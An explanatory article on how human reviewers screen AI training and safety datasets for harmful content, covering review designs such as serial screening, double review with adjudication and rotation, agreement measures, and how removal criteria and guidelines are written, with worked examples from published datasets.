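# Human review of AI training data for harmful content

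## What do human reviewers do when training data is prepared?

A language model learns from a large body of text, and in some cases images or recordings, that its developers gather. Much of it comes from the open web, so it includes pornography, racist abuse, advice on hurting people and people's phone numbers. Many developers try to remove some of this before training. Software does most of the deleting, but human reviewers also read material and decide what stays, check samples, and label the examples used to train the software.

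What reviewers see depends on the kind of training data. Most of it is pretraining text, documents from which the model learns to predict the next word. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model pretrained on 1.56 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 million hours to read them all. Fine-tuning examples come later and are far fewer. Each usually pairs a prompt with a response for the model to imitate. A preference comparison contains two responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better, and training shifts the model towards the better one.

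Harmful text that should be removed from a pretraining corpus may be needed in another dataset. A comparison meant to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests needs both a good answer and a bad one, so a reviewer who deleted the bad answer would make the pair useless. Data for training safety classifiers also needs harmful examples. The dataset behind *SEA-Guard* (2026), a classifier for Southeast Asian languages, deliberately includes unsafe samples.

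Developers have no common list of what to remove. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, include hate speech, harassment, trolling, bullying and profanity in abuse. Google's safety objectives for LaMDA covered harmful suggestions and unfair bias. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, aimed their word filter at pornographic spam and tried to keep ordinary sexual vocabulary. Some material, most clearly sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess. Developers often look for personal information at the same stage, such as addresses and card numbers, which is a privacy problem even when it isn't offensive.

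### The basic terms

A reviewer is a person who decides whether an item stays in a dataset, or who labels it as harmful. Many papers use the term "annotator", or "crowdworker" for someone who takes these tasks through an online platform. An item is the unit the reviewer judges, such as a document, a sentence, an image, a video clip, or a prompt with its response. A filter is a rule, word list or trained classifier that removes items without human review.

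To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose a dataset holds 10,000 items, of which 200 are harmful under the screening criteria (the written rules for what to remove). Reviewers remove 180 items, 150 of which are harmful.

- Prevalence is the harmful share of the dataset: 200 / 10,000 = 2%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the review finds: 150 / 200 = 75%. The other 50 are misses.
- A false removal is the removal of an item that the criteria would keep. There are 30.

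The cleaned dataset has 9,820 items and still contains the 50 misses, a prevalence of about 0.5%. The number of removals, 180, is the only figure here that the team knows without extra work. To calculate recall, someone has to find out how many harmful items the reviewers missed.

The share of items that a filter flags is also easily mistaken for the prevalence of harmful content. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a classifier gave 4.7% of the distinct documents in a sample of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, a harm score of 3 or more, the researchers' threshold for "harmful". A second labelling of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical mistakes were domain registration records, chemical safety data sheets, and source code. Of the documents with a score of exactly 3, 85% scored below the threshold the second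 time. The researchers kept the flagged documents for an experiment, but if they had used the scores as a filter, they would have wrongly removed a large share of the documents they deleted. The true prevalence is not necessarily below 4.7%, because it also depends on how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

### Three jobs that go by one name

A phrase like "we manually reviewed the data" can describe three quite different jobs.

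Reviewers may read every item in a small dataset. For example, a hospital might write 3,000 questions and answers to fine-tune a model for patients, then have two nurses go through them all and delete 40 answers that recommend dangerous doses. The nurses chose every deletion and looked at everything that remains, though they may have missed something.

Reviewers spot-check a large dataset to estimate how much of it is harmful. Suppose a company has bought 10 million web pages, and a reviewer reads 500 of them, drawn at random, and finds 10 harmful. The best estimate is then that 2% of the pages, or about 200,000, are harmful. Deleting the 10 would leave almost all of the harmful pages in place. The company instead uses the estimate to decide whether to accept the dataset, send it back or filter it.

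In the third job, reviewers label examples that developers use to train a filter. Suppose reviewers label 20,000 of a forum's 50 million posts as harmful or harmless. Developers train a classifier on these labels, and the forum's engineers use it to delete a million of the remaining posts. The reviewers haven't read most of the posts that were deleted or most of those that were kept. The classifier also learns the reviewers' habits. If they tend to label frank medical descriptions as pornography, it will probably delete thousands of such descriptions.

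Vidgen and Derczynski found 63 public datasets, released between 2016 and 2020, that people had labelled to train classifiers of abusive language. They point out that nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on such a dataset, and that the datasets had received little scrutiny.

A newer variant skips the training. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning that models write out before they answer, eight annotators labelled a subset of sentences. The researchers put some of these labelled sentences into a prompt as examples and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the full dataset. They report that the mix of labels was almost the same in the human and Claude labels (a divergence of 0.035 bits, where 0 means identical), which they take as a sign of strong consistency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two labellers can both call 10% of sentences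 harmful but pick different sentences.

### What model developers report

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) give evidence of how often language model developers describe these practices. They examined 55 technical reports on English-language models, most of which they chose from six public leaderboards. They read the passages on pretraining data, searched for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias", and sorted what they found into eight strategies for keeping harmful content out of the data. The counts below are of the models they list under each strategy.

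| Strategy | How it works | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative source | Use only sources that researchers already trust, such as Wikipedia | 7 |
| Document seeding | Pick web pages by a rule of thumb, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | 5 |
| Quality-based | Keep documents that resemble a trusted sample | 5 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove what a trained classifier rates as harmful | 4 |
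| Rule-based | Remove text by word lists or similar rules | 3 |
| URL blacklist | Leave out blacklisted websites | 1 |
| Human-in-the-loop | Involve people in building the dataset | 3 |
| Safety policy | Rely on the developer's own policy and assessment | 4 |
| Not mentioned | | 10 |

The table lists 37 different models, some in more than one row. Three are under "human-in-the-loop", and ten, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, are under "not mentioned". These counts can't be converted into shares of the 55 reports, because Stranisci and Hardmeier mostly list only the latest release of each model family and give no count of reports without a strategy. Any developer of the ten "not mentioned" models may still have filtered heavily and employed hundreds of reviewers without writing about it.

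The figure of three also understates how much human judgement goes into filtering. Some of the toxicity classifiers in the table were trained on hate speech that people had labelled, often years earlier for another project. Those people did the third job without working on the model's own data.

As for the three models themselves, people did something different in each case, and in none did it amount to reading a pretraining corpus.

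The open research collaboration BigScience built ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 natural and 13 programming languages, to train its model BLOOM. People's main role was choosing sources. Participants in a series of hackathons helped fill a catalogue of 252 sources, others proposed 456 websites, and 62% of the final corpus came from material the community selected in these ways. The other 38% came from OSCAR, an existing web crawl. For that part, native speakers of 13 languages set the filter cutoffs, using a visual tool that showed the effect of each setting. They also adapted the list of flagged words to their language, with instructions to aim for high precision, which means letting some spam through to avoid false removals. The filters together removed between 5.2% of documents (Basque) and 48.8% (Bengali), but most of the filters target repetition, stray page code and other junk, so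 these percentages are a poor measure of how much harmful content was removed. Choosing sources lets one decision cover a great deal of text, but it leaves most of the text in a chosen source unread.

Thoppilan and colleagues used human labels to build a filter for LaMDA's fine-tuning data. Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, totalling 48,000 turns. Some conversations were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and in some the crowdworkers tried to provoke a bad answer. Other crowdworkers then judged each response against the safety objectives with a yes, no or maybe. A response counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two of three people answered that the response did not violate it. The researchers trained the model to predict these ratings, along with ratings of how sensible, specific and interesting a response was. They used the predictions to score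 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000, and fine-tuned the model on those. Turns could be rejected for being dull as well as for being unsafe, so the 1.7 million rejected turns don't show how common unsafe content was. The model had already been pretrained, so the filter affected only the later fine-tuning.

The third model is Microsoft's Phi-3.5. Its place on the list is harder to explain, because the red team described in the Phi-3 papers judged a model's answers rather than the training data. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this team, a group that attacks a model to expose its faults, repeatedly examined the smallest Phi-3 model, and that the developers built additional post-training datasets in response. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) adds that the red team worked independently of the staff who did the safety training, and that its harm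 categories, which included phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence, did not necessarily match those in the preference data.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also say that standard templates for documenting datasets and models led to fuller reports at first, but that more recent reports still follow the templates while describing filtering in very general terms. The passage they quote from Google's Gemma report mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers".

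Some papers from 2026 give more detail than the Gemma passage about who the reviewers were and how much each of them read, though these papers deal with safety datasets and audits, not with the preparation of a large model's pretraining text. The *SEA-Guard* team hired 32 graduate students, all native speakers of the languages concerned. Each had to pass a test before reviewing 100 samples per language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, two linguistics students judged 500 sentences.

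### Why dataset papers mention manual screening

Researchers who publish a dataset at a conference have a practical reason to write about screening because the conference may ask about it. NeurIPS (2021), one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors that drew on earlier proposals for documenting datasets and models. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* adopted much of that checklist for language research. In 2024, the machine learning conference ICML also asked authors whether they had discussed personal information or offensive content in their data, explaining that it wanted to encourage discussion of undesirable properties. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) similarly suggested that peer reviewers ask how researchers filter racist language or violent imagery from a new dataset.

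The checklist question covers both personal information and offensive content, so a "yes" can be hard to interpret. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could verify checklist answers in 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2022. They chose ten at random and five because they involved crowdsourcing or human subjects. Four of the 15 papers had answered "yes" to this question. For one of the four, the supporting passage that Liu and Shah reproduce is about the anonymity of online participants and doesn't address offensive content. They still treated the "yes" as correct, which seems fair given the question's wording.

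ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language processing, asks the most detailed question about offensive content. Its question B4 asks what steps authors took to check for such content, and the guidance tells them to explain how they checked, for instance "with a script, manually on a sample". Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The guidance also says that offensive content is not necessarily bad, since swear words occur naturally in text and some researchers study hate speech. B4 does not ask how large the sample was, how many people read it, what rules they applied or how much they removed, so authors can answer in one sentence and often do.

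If a study used human annotators, ACL Rolling Review also asks on the same form for the full instructions, the recruitment method, the pay and the annotators' basic demographics. Authors who skim their own dataset may not think of themselves as annotators, though, and could skip these questions in good faith.

Answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist used to be visible only during review. Under the policy in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL-family conferences include the completed checklist as an appendix, so anyone can now look up a dataset creator's answers. The 2026 NeurIPS checklist, by contrast, has no separate question on offensive content. The closest item in the NeurIPS guidance is a request that authors who scrape data from the internet describe how they avoided releasing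 unsafe images.

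## How is a screening in several rounds organised?

The paper on Oogiri-GO, a 2023 dataset of jokes, describes the screening in more detail than a one-sentence checklist answer would. Oogiri is a Japanese comedy game in which players respond to a question or a picture with a funny line. Models were trained to write such lines on 95% of the samples, and the other 5% were kept for testing.

They first collected more than 200,000 samples in English, Chinese and Japanese from the Oogiri platform Bokete and from sites such as Twitter and Weibo. Then they asked a model to answer yes or no on whether each sample was safe, which left about 160,000. Finally, people screened the rest in two rounds, with different people in each, which left more than 130,000. *A Causality-aware Paradigm for Evaluating Creativity of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), by the same team, identifies the model as Qwen-VL,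 which handles both text and images. It lists bias, violence, explicit content and offensive language among the things the team wanted to keep out.

The two manual rounds removed at most about 30,000 of the 160,000 samples that the model had passed, or about 19%, since at least 130,000 were left. The counts in the *Oogiri-GO Dataset Card* add up to 134,148, which means that people removed about 26,000 samples, or 16%. Because 160,000 is rounded, the true share could be a few points higher or lower.

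The totals don't show how many of the removed jokes were harmful and how many were removed by mistake or for some other reason. If all of them were harmful, roughly one in six of the jokes Qwen-VL had passed was harmful, and the model was a poor filter.

The creators do not report how many reviewers took part, how many samples each round removed, or how often reviewers agreed. If one person read each sample in each round, the two rounds took at least about 294,000 readings, or over 800 hours at ten seconds each. The number of reviewers matters because two people would have been worn out long before the end, while forty might have applied different standards.

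The number of samples removed in each round would help to show whether the second round was worth holding. Suppose the first group removed 25,000 samples and the second only 1,000. Then either there was little left to find or the second group approved most samples too readily. If the first group removed 14,000 and the second 12,000, either the first group missed a great deal or the second was much stricter.

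The screening also used translation software, presumably because few reviewers read all three languages well. This is a weakness when screening jokes, because puns and slurs often disappear in translation. A reviewer reading the translation could approve a joke that a native speaker would have removed.

The manual rounds appear to be serial screening, in which each later round covers only the items that the earlier round kept. The second group can catch harmful items that the first group missed, but nobody rechecks what the first group removed, so items removed by mistake are not restored. The second group also know, even without seeing any labels, that a colleague has already passed every item they review. Because the removed items never get a second review, the team can't calculate how often the two groups would have agreed.

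Good records don't require a large team. *SITO* (2026), a set of test cases for a commercial safety filter, had only one annotator available, but it recorded a decision for every case and released the decisions with reasons. It excluded 68 cases: 43 were unrealistic, 22 were ambiguous, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was in the wrong language. These are evaluation data rather than training data, and a single reviewer's decisions can't show whether anyone else would have agreed. Still, readers can check each exclusion, which they can't do for the roughly 26,000 jokes removed from Oogiri-GO.

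### When a model goes first

Qwen-VL removed at least 40,000 samples before the manual rounds began. People then read only the samples it had kept, so they could catch those it should have removed but couldn't recover any it had removed by mistake.

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, did the opposite with jokes they had collected from another Oogiri website to evaluate models. GPT-4o flagged jokes that might be discriminatory, violent, sexual or otherwise inappropriate. People then read all the flagged jokes and removed those they also found inappropriate. They could keep a harmless joke that GPT-4o had flagged, but any harmful joke it had not flagged stayed in the data.

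Reading only the flagged items saves a lot of work. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) used two models to check 21,450 comments for offensive language. Both models flagged 1,258 of them, and people confirmed 891 as offensive, so 29% of the joint flags were wrong by human judgement. The human annotators did not see the other 20,192 comments, including any that only one model had flagged. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted offensive comments in order to study the replies to them, and a miss only meant one fewer example. In a screening meant to remove harmful content, each miss would have gone into the training data.

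Different rounds can check for different things. *SalamahBench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of Arabic language models, began with two automated judges. One human role was to settle the prompts on which the judges disagreed. Another was to review the combined set, including the prompts on which the judges had agreed, and remove those that could not really elicit a harmful response. A third was to check whether each remaining prompt was in the right harm category. Correcting a prompt's category doesn't show whether the earlier decision on harm was right, so the total number of corrections across all rounds would be meaningless as an error count.

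### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

In independent double review, two people judge the same item without seeing each other's decision. If they disagree or either is unsure, a third person decides. This step is called adjudication.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review step by step. The team needed real footage of wars, disasters and other crises for a benchmark that tests detectors of AI-generated video. Reviewers mostly judged general quality: whether a clip was sharp enough, the right length, in the right category and not a duplicate. They also checked for risks such as privacy-sensitive content, which was the closest they came to screening for harm.

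Software cut 675 source videos into 5,774 clips. Each clip went to two of seven volunteers, who independently chose "retain", "reject" or "uncertain". This made 11,548 decisions, or about 1,650 per person. If the two reviewers disagreed or either chose "uncertain", one of four other volunteers made the final decision. The team kept 2,426 clips and rejected 3,348.

The "uncertain" option is useful because it stops reviewers from guessing. But if both reviewers choose it, the adjudicator gives the only definite opinion on the clip, which can leave the decision to one person.

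Because every clip received two decisions, the team could calculate the share of clips on which reviewers agreed, and kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Liang and colleagues do not report either figure, or the number of clips that went to adjudication, in their account of the review, so it is unclear how many of the 3,348 rejections two people supported and how many depended on an adjudicator.

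If two reviewers decide independently, their results also give a rough estimate of how many harmful items both missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 80 harmful items, reviewer B finds 70, and 56 items are on both lists. B found 70% of A's items. If B is equally good at finding the harmful items that A missed, B's 70 items are 70% of the total, so the dataset contains about 100 harmful items. Together they found 94, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some and counting how many of the tagged fish appear in the next catch.

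The estimate of 6 misses is too low if A and B tend to overlook the same items, because their lists then overlap more than they would if A and B missed items independently. False alarms that appear on only one list raise the estimate.

Teams also have to decide what the adjudicator may see. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), an evaluation of generated marketing-style content, a third reviewer adjudicated 201 disputed candidates without seeing the earlier scores. The researchers had decided beforehand that the third reviewer's score would replace the first two if they differed by two points or more, and that the third reviewer would settle disputed violations. They reported the agreement between the first two reviewers separately, which is good practice because the final labels don't show where those reviewers disagreed.

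However, an adjudicator who cannot see the earlier decisions may miss a problem that a reviewer noticed, such as a coded racist phrase in the middle of a long document. A sensible compromise would be to give the adjudicator the location of the problem but not the reviewer's verdict.

Some teams drop disputed items instead of adjudicating them. For *Overcoming Low-Resource Barriers in Tulu* (2025), three annotators independently labelled YouTube comments in Tulu, a language of southern India, to build a dataset for detecting offensive language. When all three chose different labels, the team excluded the comment as ambiguous. This saves work, but leaves a classifier with fewer training examples of the comments that people find hard to label. If the aim is to keep harmful text out of a pretraining corpus, dropping disputed items may be safer, though it also removes more harmless text.

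### Passing items around the team

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Explicit*, rotated videos among ten annotators to label DeepHarm-7K, a dataset of 7,110 short videos for training and testing a detector of harmful video. They divided the videos evenly, and each annotator labelled their share alone. Each share then went to a second person and then a third, so every video received three independent labels, which makes 21,330 labels for the final dataset alone.

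The team settled controversial videos by majority vote and wrote down the reasons. The description of the vote, in which seven of the ten team members decide the label, could mean that seven people voted or that a label needed seven votes. It is also unclear whether a two-to-one split among the original labels counted as controversial.

A rotation gives the team more information about disagreements than double review does. If two colleagues repeatedly outvote the same annotator, the team can review that person's labels or check whether the instructions are unclear. With only two labels per item, a disagreement doesn't show which annotator departs from the others' judgement. Li and colleagues report a kappa for a random sample of 1,600 videos, but not how many videos were disputed or how often each annotator was in the minority.

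After the labelling, three team members made a final pass to remove low-quality videos and adjust the balance between categories, not to remove harmful videos. Annotators had also flagged videos as unsuitable if they were too explicit or too simple, because the researchers were mainly interested in subtle harm. The share of harmful videos in the final dataset, 45%, therefore does not show how common such videos are on the platforms.

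In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) collected several labels per item on a larger scale, for a dataset of conversations with language models meant for training safety classifiers. Twelve annotators produced 86,736 annotations, with at least three for each instance according to the paper, and a majority vote decided whether a conversation was safe. The annotators worked through 11 batches of 1,000 to 3,000 samples, and the team audited 10–15% of each batch. An audit can catch errors that most of the annotators share, which a majority vote can't.

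### Sending work back

A reviewer can also return faulty work to the person who did it. The best-documented case here is a benchmark for software that turns scanned documents into text, and does not involve harmful content. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* and needed accurate transcriptions of 570 documents.

An annotator first corrected a machine transcription. An inspector then marked the remaining errors and sent the document back, the annotator fixed them, and the inspector checked the marked passages again. This continued until the inspector was satisfied. Of the 570 documents, 188 passed at the first inspection, 376 needed one or two rounds of correction, and 6 needed more. Senior staff then audited a random sample, for example 10% of a batch, and if the sample's accuracy was below 98%, the whole batch went back to the inspectors.

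The annotator and the inspector don't work independently in this design. The inspector starts from the annotator's version, and the annotator sees the inspector's objections. The records show how much work needed correction, and the audit estimates how many errors remain, but neither measures how often two people working separately would agree. The repeat check covers only the marked passages, so an error that the inspector missed the first time will probably remain at least until the audit, which may not include that document.

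Returning items to the annotator for correction works well for transcription, where there is usually a correct answer. It would also suit some screening tasks, such as checking that a reviewer has deleted every phone number from a document. It is less suitable for deciding whether a joke is racist. An annotator who gets such a joke back may change the label just to be done with it, and unless the team saves the original label, the change will look like a corrected mistake.

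### Double reading for part of the dataset

Reading everything several times takes a lot of work, so some teams do it for only a small part of the data. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), which labels toxic content in song lyrics, all four annotators read the same 158 segments, and each of the other 2,238 had only one reader. This took 2,870 readings, compared with the 9,584 needed for all four to read everything.

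The shared segments give an estimate of how well the annotators agree, which is informative about the rest if the shared segments are typical. The other 2,238 segments each kept their single label, so any errors in those labels went uncorrected.

A team that can have only part of its data labelled more than once may well choose the test data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six annotators labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. The 1,200 evaluation comments had three or six labels each, 4,350 in all, while the 3,800 training comments had one each. The evaluation set was 24% of the comments but took 53% of the labelling. This is reasonable, because errors in a test set distort every result measured on it, but a description of careful multiple review may then apply only to the part of a dataset that the model never trains on.

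The table compares what each design can show, assuming that the team keeps every decision.

| Design | What a later reviewer sees | What happens to a disputed item | What the team can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial screening | Only items that the earlier round kept | The later round can remove it, but can't restore an item already removed | Removals per round, but not agreement |
| Independent double review with adjudication | The item, but not the other decision | An adjudicator decides | Agreement, kappa, the share of disputed items, and a rough estimate of joint misses |
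| Rotation | The item, but not the earlier labels | The team votes | Agreement among three or more people, and how often each is outvoted |
| Return for correction | The first person's work | It goes back until the inspector accepts it | Share accepted at once, and number of returns |
| Shared subset | For shared items, the item but not the other labels | Fixed rules settle shared items; other items have no second opinion | Agreement on the subset, as an estimate for the rest |

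### What makes a round independent

Each new round needs different reviewers. If the same reviewer reads an item again a month later, the team learns whether that reviewer is consistent, but the reviewer is likely to miss the same things both times. Oogiri-GO used different reviewers in its second round.

The later reviewer should also not know what the earlier one decided. Reviewers who see that a colleague marked a post as harmless may read it less carefully, or hesitate to contradict the colleague if they are more senior. Serial screening can't fully hide the earlier decision, because only items kept in the first round reach the second. A team could get around this by mixing some removed items back in without telling the reviewers which they are. That would also show how many of the first round's removals the second group would have kept.

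Hints from software can have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues showed their first-round reviewers automatic warnings about clips that might be duplicates, 1,269 in all. The reviewers could ignore the warnings, but two reviewers who follow the same wrong warning will agree and both be mistaken. In DeepHarm-7K, the annotators had collected the videos themselves, partly by searching for keywords linked to known kinds of harm, so an annotator who found a video this way might already have expected it to be harmful.

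How a team assigns items also affects whether it can detect differences between reviewers. With random assignment, each reviewer gets a similar mixture, so if one removes 10% and another 2%, they probably apply different standards. Liang and colleagues balanced the assignments by type of event and by whether a clip had a duplicate warning, which serves much the same purpose. For *ChineseHarm-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting harmful Chinese text, three annotators each handled two categories instead. This lets annotators become expert in their categories and probably makes the labels within each category more consistent. But if the gambling labels are stricter than the fraud labels, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the content or the annotator.

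Reviewers can make the same mistakes even when the procedure is well run. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish hate speech dataset in which three annotators labelled every text in the first round. They still marked many offensive texts as neutral, particularly political hate and misogyny. The researchers explain that annotators often dismissed the offensive tone of texts they agreed with. A majority vote offers little protection when two of the three annotators share the opinion expressed in a text, and their agreement would make the wrong label look more reliable. The team improved the guidelines and held a second round of annotation. Unlike Oogiri-GO's second round, this one was meant to replace labels that the team no longer trusted.

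## How are the criteria for removal written and applied?

If a team begins with an aim as broad as "no offensive content", reviewers have to guess whether to remove a history page that quotes a racist speech, or a novel whose villain threatens to kill someone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves unclear whether people may quote such language to teach.

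A rule can also sound clear but fail in use. For example, "Remove content that demeans groups" seems clear until a reviewer has to decide whether it covers a joke about lawyers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the term "consequential ambiguity" for the disagreement that arises when people with different views try to decide whether real cases comply with a statement. Teams therefore usually find the gaps in a rule by trying it on real items.

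### From an aim to a rule

Teams often start with a list of harms, such as the one used for Oogiri-GO, which covers bias, violence, explicit content and offensive language. Reviewers can use such a list to identify topics to watch for, but it gives them little guidance on what to remove. A war memoir, for example, is full of violence but may not be harmful.

Definitions make the criteria more specific, but organisations define the same term differently. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, reprint several short definitions of hate speech in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). The definition from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, allows people to demean others for their profession, so it would not cover the sentence "lawyers are vermin". Under OpenAI's definition, the sentence is harassment rather than hate,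 because lawyers are not a protected group. The definition from AEGIS, the forerunner of Aegis2.0, includes insults and distasteful content, so a reviewer could well call the sentence hate speech. A team that removes hate speech but not harassment would keep the sentence under the first two definitions and might remove it under AEGIS.

Some definitions of harmful content are much broader. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026), which generates harmful comments for evaluation, includes persistently changing the subject to obstruct a discussion. That criterion makes sense for a forum, but applying it to a pretraining corpus would mean deleting posts that are merely annoying.

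Berlin and Swanda's rule for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Reviewers should flag a conversation only if it has all three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The rest of the document lists types of behaviour, distinguishes harassment from neighbouring categories, works through examples of what does and does not count, and records a ruling for each disputed case that the team has investigated. To write such rules, the team merged a public description, the human reviewers' workbook and the instructions inside its software. These contradicted each other on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment, so the team had to debate and resolve each contradiction.

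Exceptions also need examples of what qualifies and what doesn't, because reviewers can stretch a word like "fiction" to cover almost anything. The examples in this table are invented.

| Exception | Keep | Remove |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A news report quotes a politician's racist insult | A fan page repeats the insult with approval |
| Education | A dictionary explains where a slur comes from | A "history of the word" page ends by mocking the group |
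| Medicine | A leaflet explains how to check testicles for lumps | A pornographic story takes place in a clinic |
| Fiction | A villain threatens an imaginary character | A "short story" threatens the author's real neighbour |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay writer uses the word about himself | A stranger uses it to abuse him |

An exception that is too wide can let through what the rule should catch. Berlin and Swanda's first harassment rule excluded political criticism of public figures. When a model applied it to a set of test conversations, it missed 26 of those that human annotators considered harassment, or 65%. Of the 26, 17 were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, which is not political criticism. After a series of narrow changes, the share missed fell to 48%, and false alarms also fell slightly.

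Exceptions can also conflict with other parts of a rule. Three AI models that applied the later rules to real chats disagreed 191 times, and at least 20 of those disagreements came from a conflict between a rule against slurs and an exception for education. In most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, each model's answer was supported by a passage in the rules. An effective fix is to state in the rules which provision takes priority.

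Reviewers need to know which part of an item to judge. When a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, Berlin and Swanda label the conversation "yes" for harmful intent and "no" for harmful content. A team preparing fine-tuning data may want to keep the conversation, because the model should learn to refuse such requests. With only one label per conversation, a reviewer who reacts to the request could delete a good example.

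### One tweet under two rules

Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, discusses a tweet that was labelled as offensive in an earlier dataset. The tweet is about its writer's own mishap and ends "Well FUCK. Curiosity killed the Cat(hy)".

For an experiment in *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a forum rule that bars any comment containing a threat, obscene language, or negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics. The tweet threatens nobody and mentions no group, but a reviewer who regards the swear word as obscene has to remove the tweet.

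Under Hou's rule, a text is toxic only if it is aggressive and explicitly targets other people. A tweet with a swear word counts as mildly aggressive, but it stays if the writer isn't attacking anyone.

The two reviewers could understand the tweet in the same way and still reach opposite decisions. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators use a separate label for comments that are toxic only because of their wording, such as slurs or name-calling. A team can then decide later whether to keep or remove these comments as a group, without rereading them.

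Hou's rule also allows a tweet in African American English whose writer jokes about being obsessed with a partner, using two words that would be insults in other settings. But remarks that attack people only by implication, as irony often does, do not count as targeting anyone, so a sarcastic post that implies a whole group is stupid could pass.

Two linguistics students trained on Hou's criteria labelled 400 tweets and agreed on 92.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. Two students without criteria, one in marketing and one in linguistics, agreed on 76.5%, with a kappa of 0.52. The criteria probably helped, but the training and the two linguistics students' similar backgrounds might have helped too, and two people in each condition are too few to separate these effects.

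### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. Reviewers following prescriptive guidelines apply one written rule, even if they disagree with it. Those following descriptive guidelines give their own view, so the labels are like survey answers.

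In one experiment, 60 crowdworkers in the UK were split at random into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a one-sentence definition, which required the post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

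| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Röttger and colleagues chose only tweets on which annotators in an earlier project had disagreed, so a kappa of 0.78 is impressive. The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. People with the short definition had probably fallen back on their own views. This is worrying because many dataset teams give their reviewers little more than a short definition.

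The experiment tested one set of guidelines on one kind of content. It also can't show that the guidelines set the right criteria for removal, since 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently.

Prescriptive guidelines are the better choice for removal decisions. A document is either kept or removed, and if reviewers follow their own opinions, the outcome depends on who happened to read it. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about social media companies, which need labels that follow their content policies. They also see an advantage in writing the rule down, because outsiders can then read it and object to it.

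Descriptive labels are more useful before the rule exists. A team could ask a few hundred people, including members of the groups most often attacked, what they think of 100 disputed items, then consider their answers when writing the rule. Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the rule may disregard minority views if marginalised people aren't involved in the process.

### Asking about features or asking about the rule

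A team with a written rule still has to decide what to ask reviewers. If the rule bans obscene language, the team could ask whether a comment contains any, then have software delete every comment marked "yes". Or it could show reviewers the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Logically, both questions should produce the same results.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that they aren't. They invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and the forum rule described above. Each code had three features, any one of which was a violation. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments and had crowdworkers judge them under one of two sets of instructions. Some crowdworkers answered yes or no to the three features without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were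 the reason. Twenty crowdworkers judged each item under each set of instructions.

The feature questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and for comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. The gap remained when the researchers told the people who judged features what the judgement was for, for instance that comments should be respectful.

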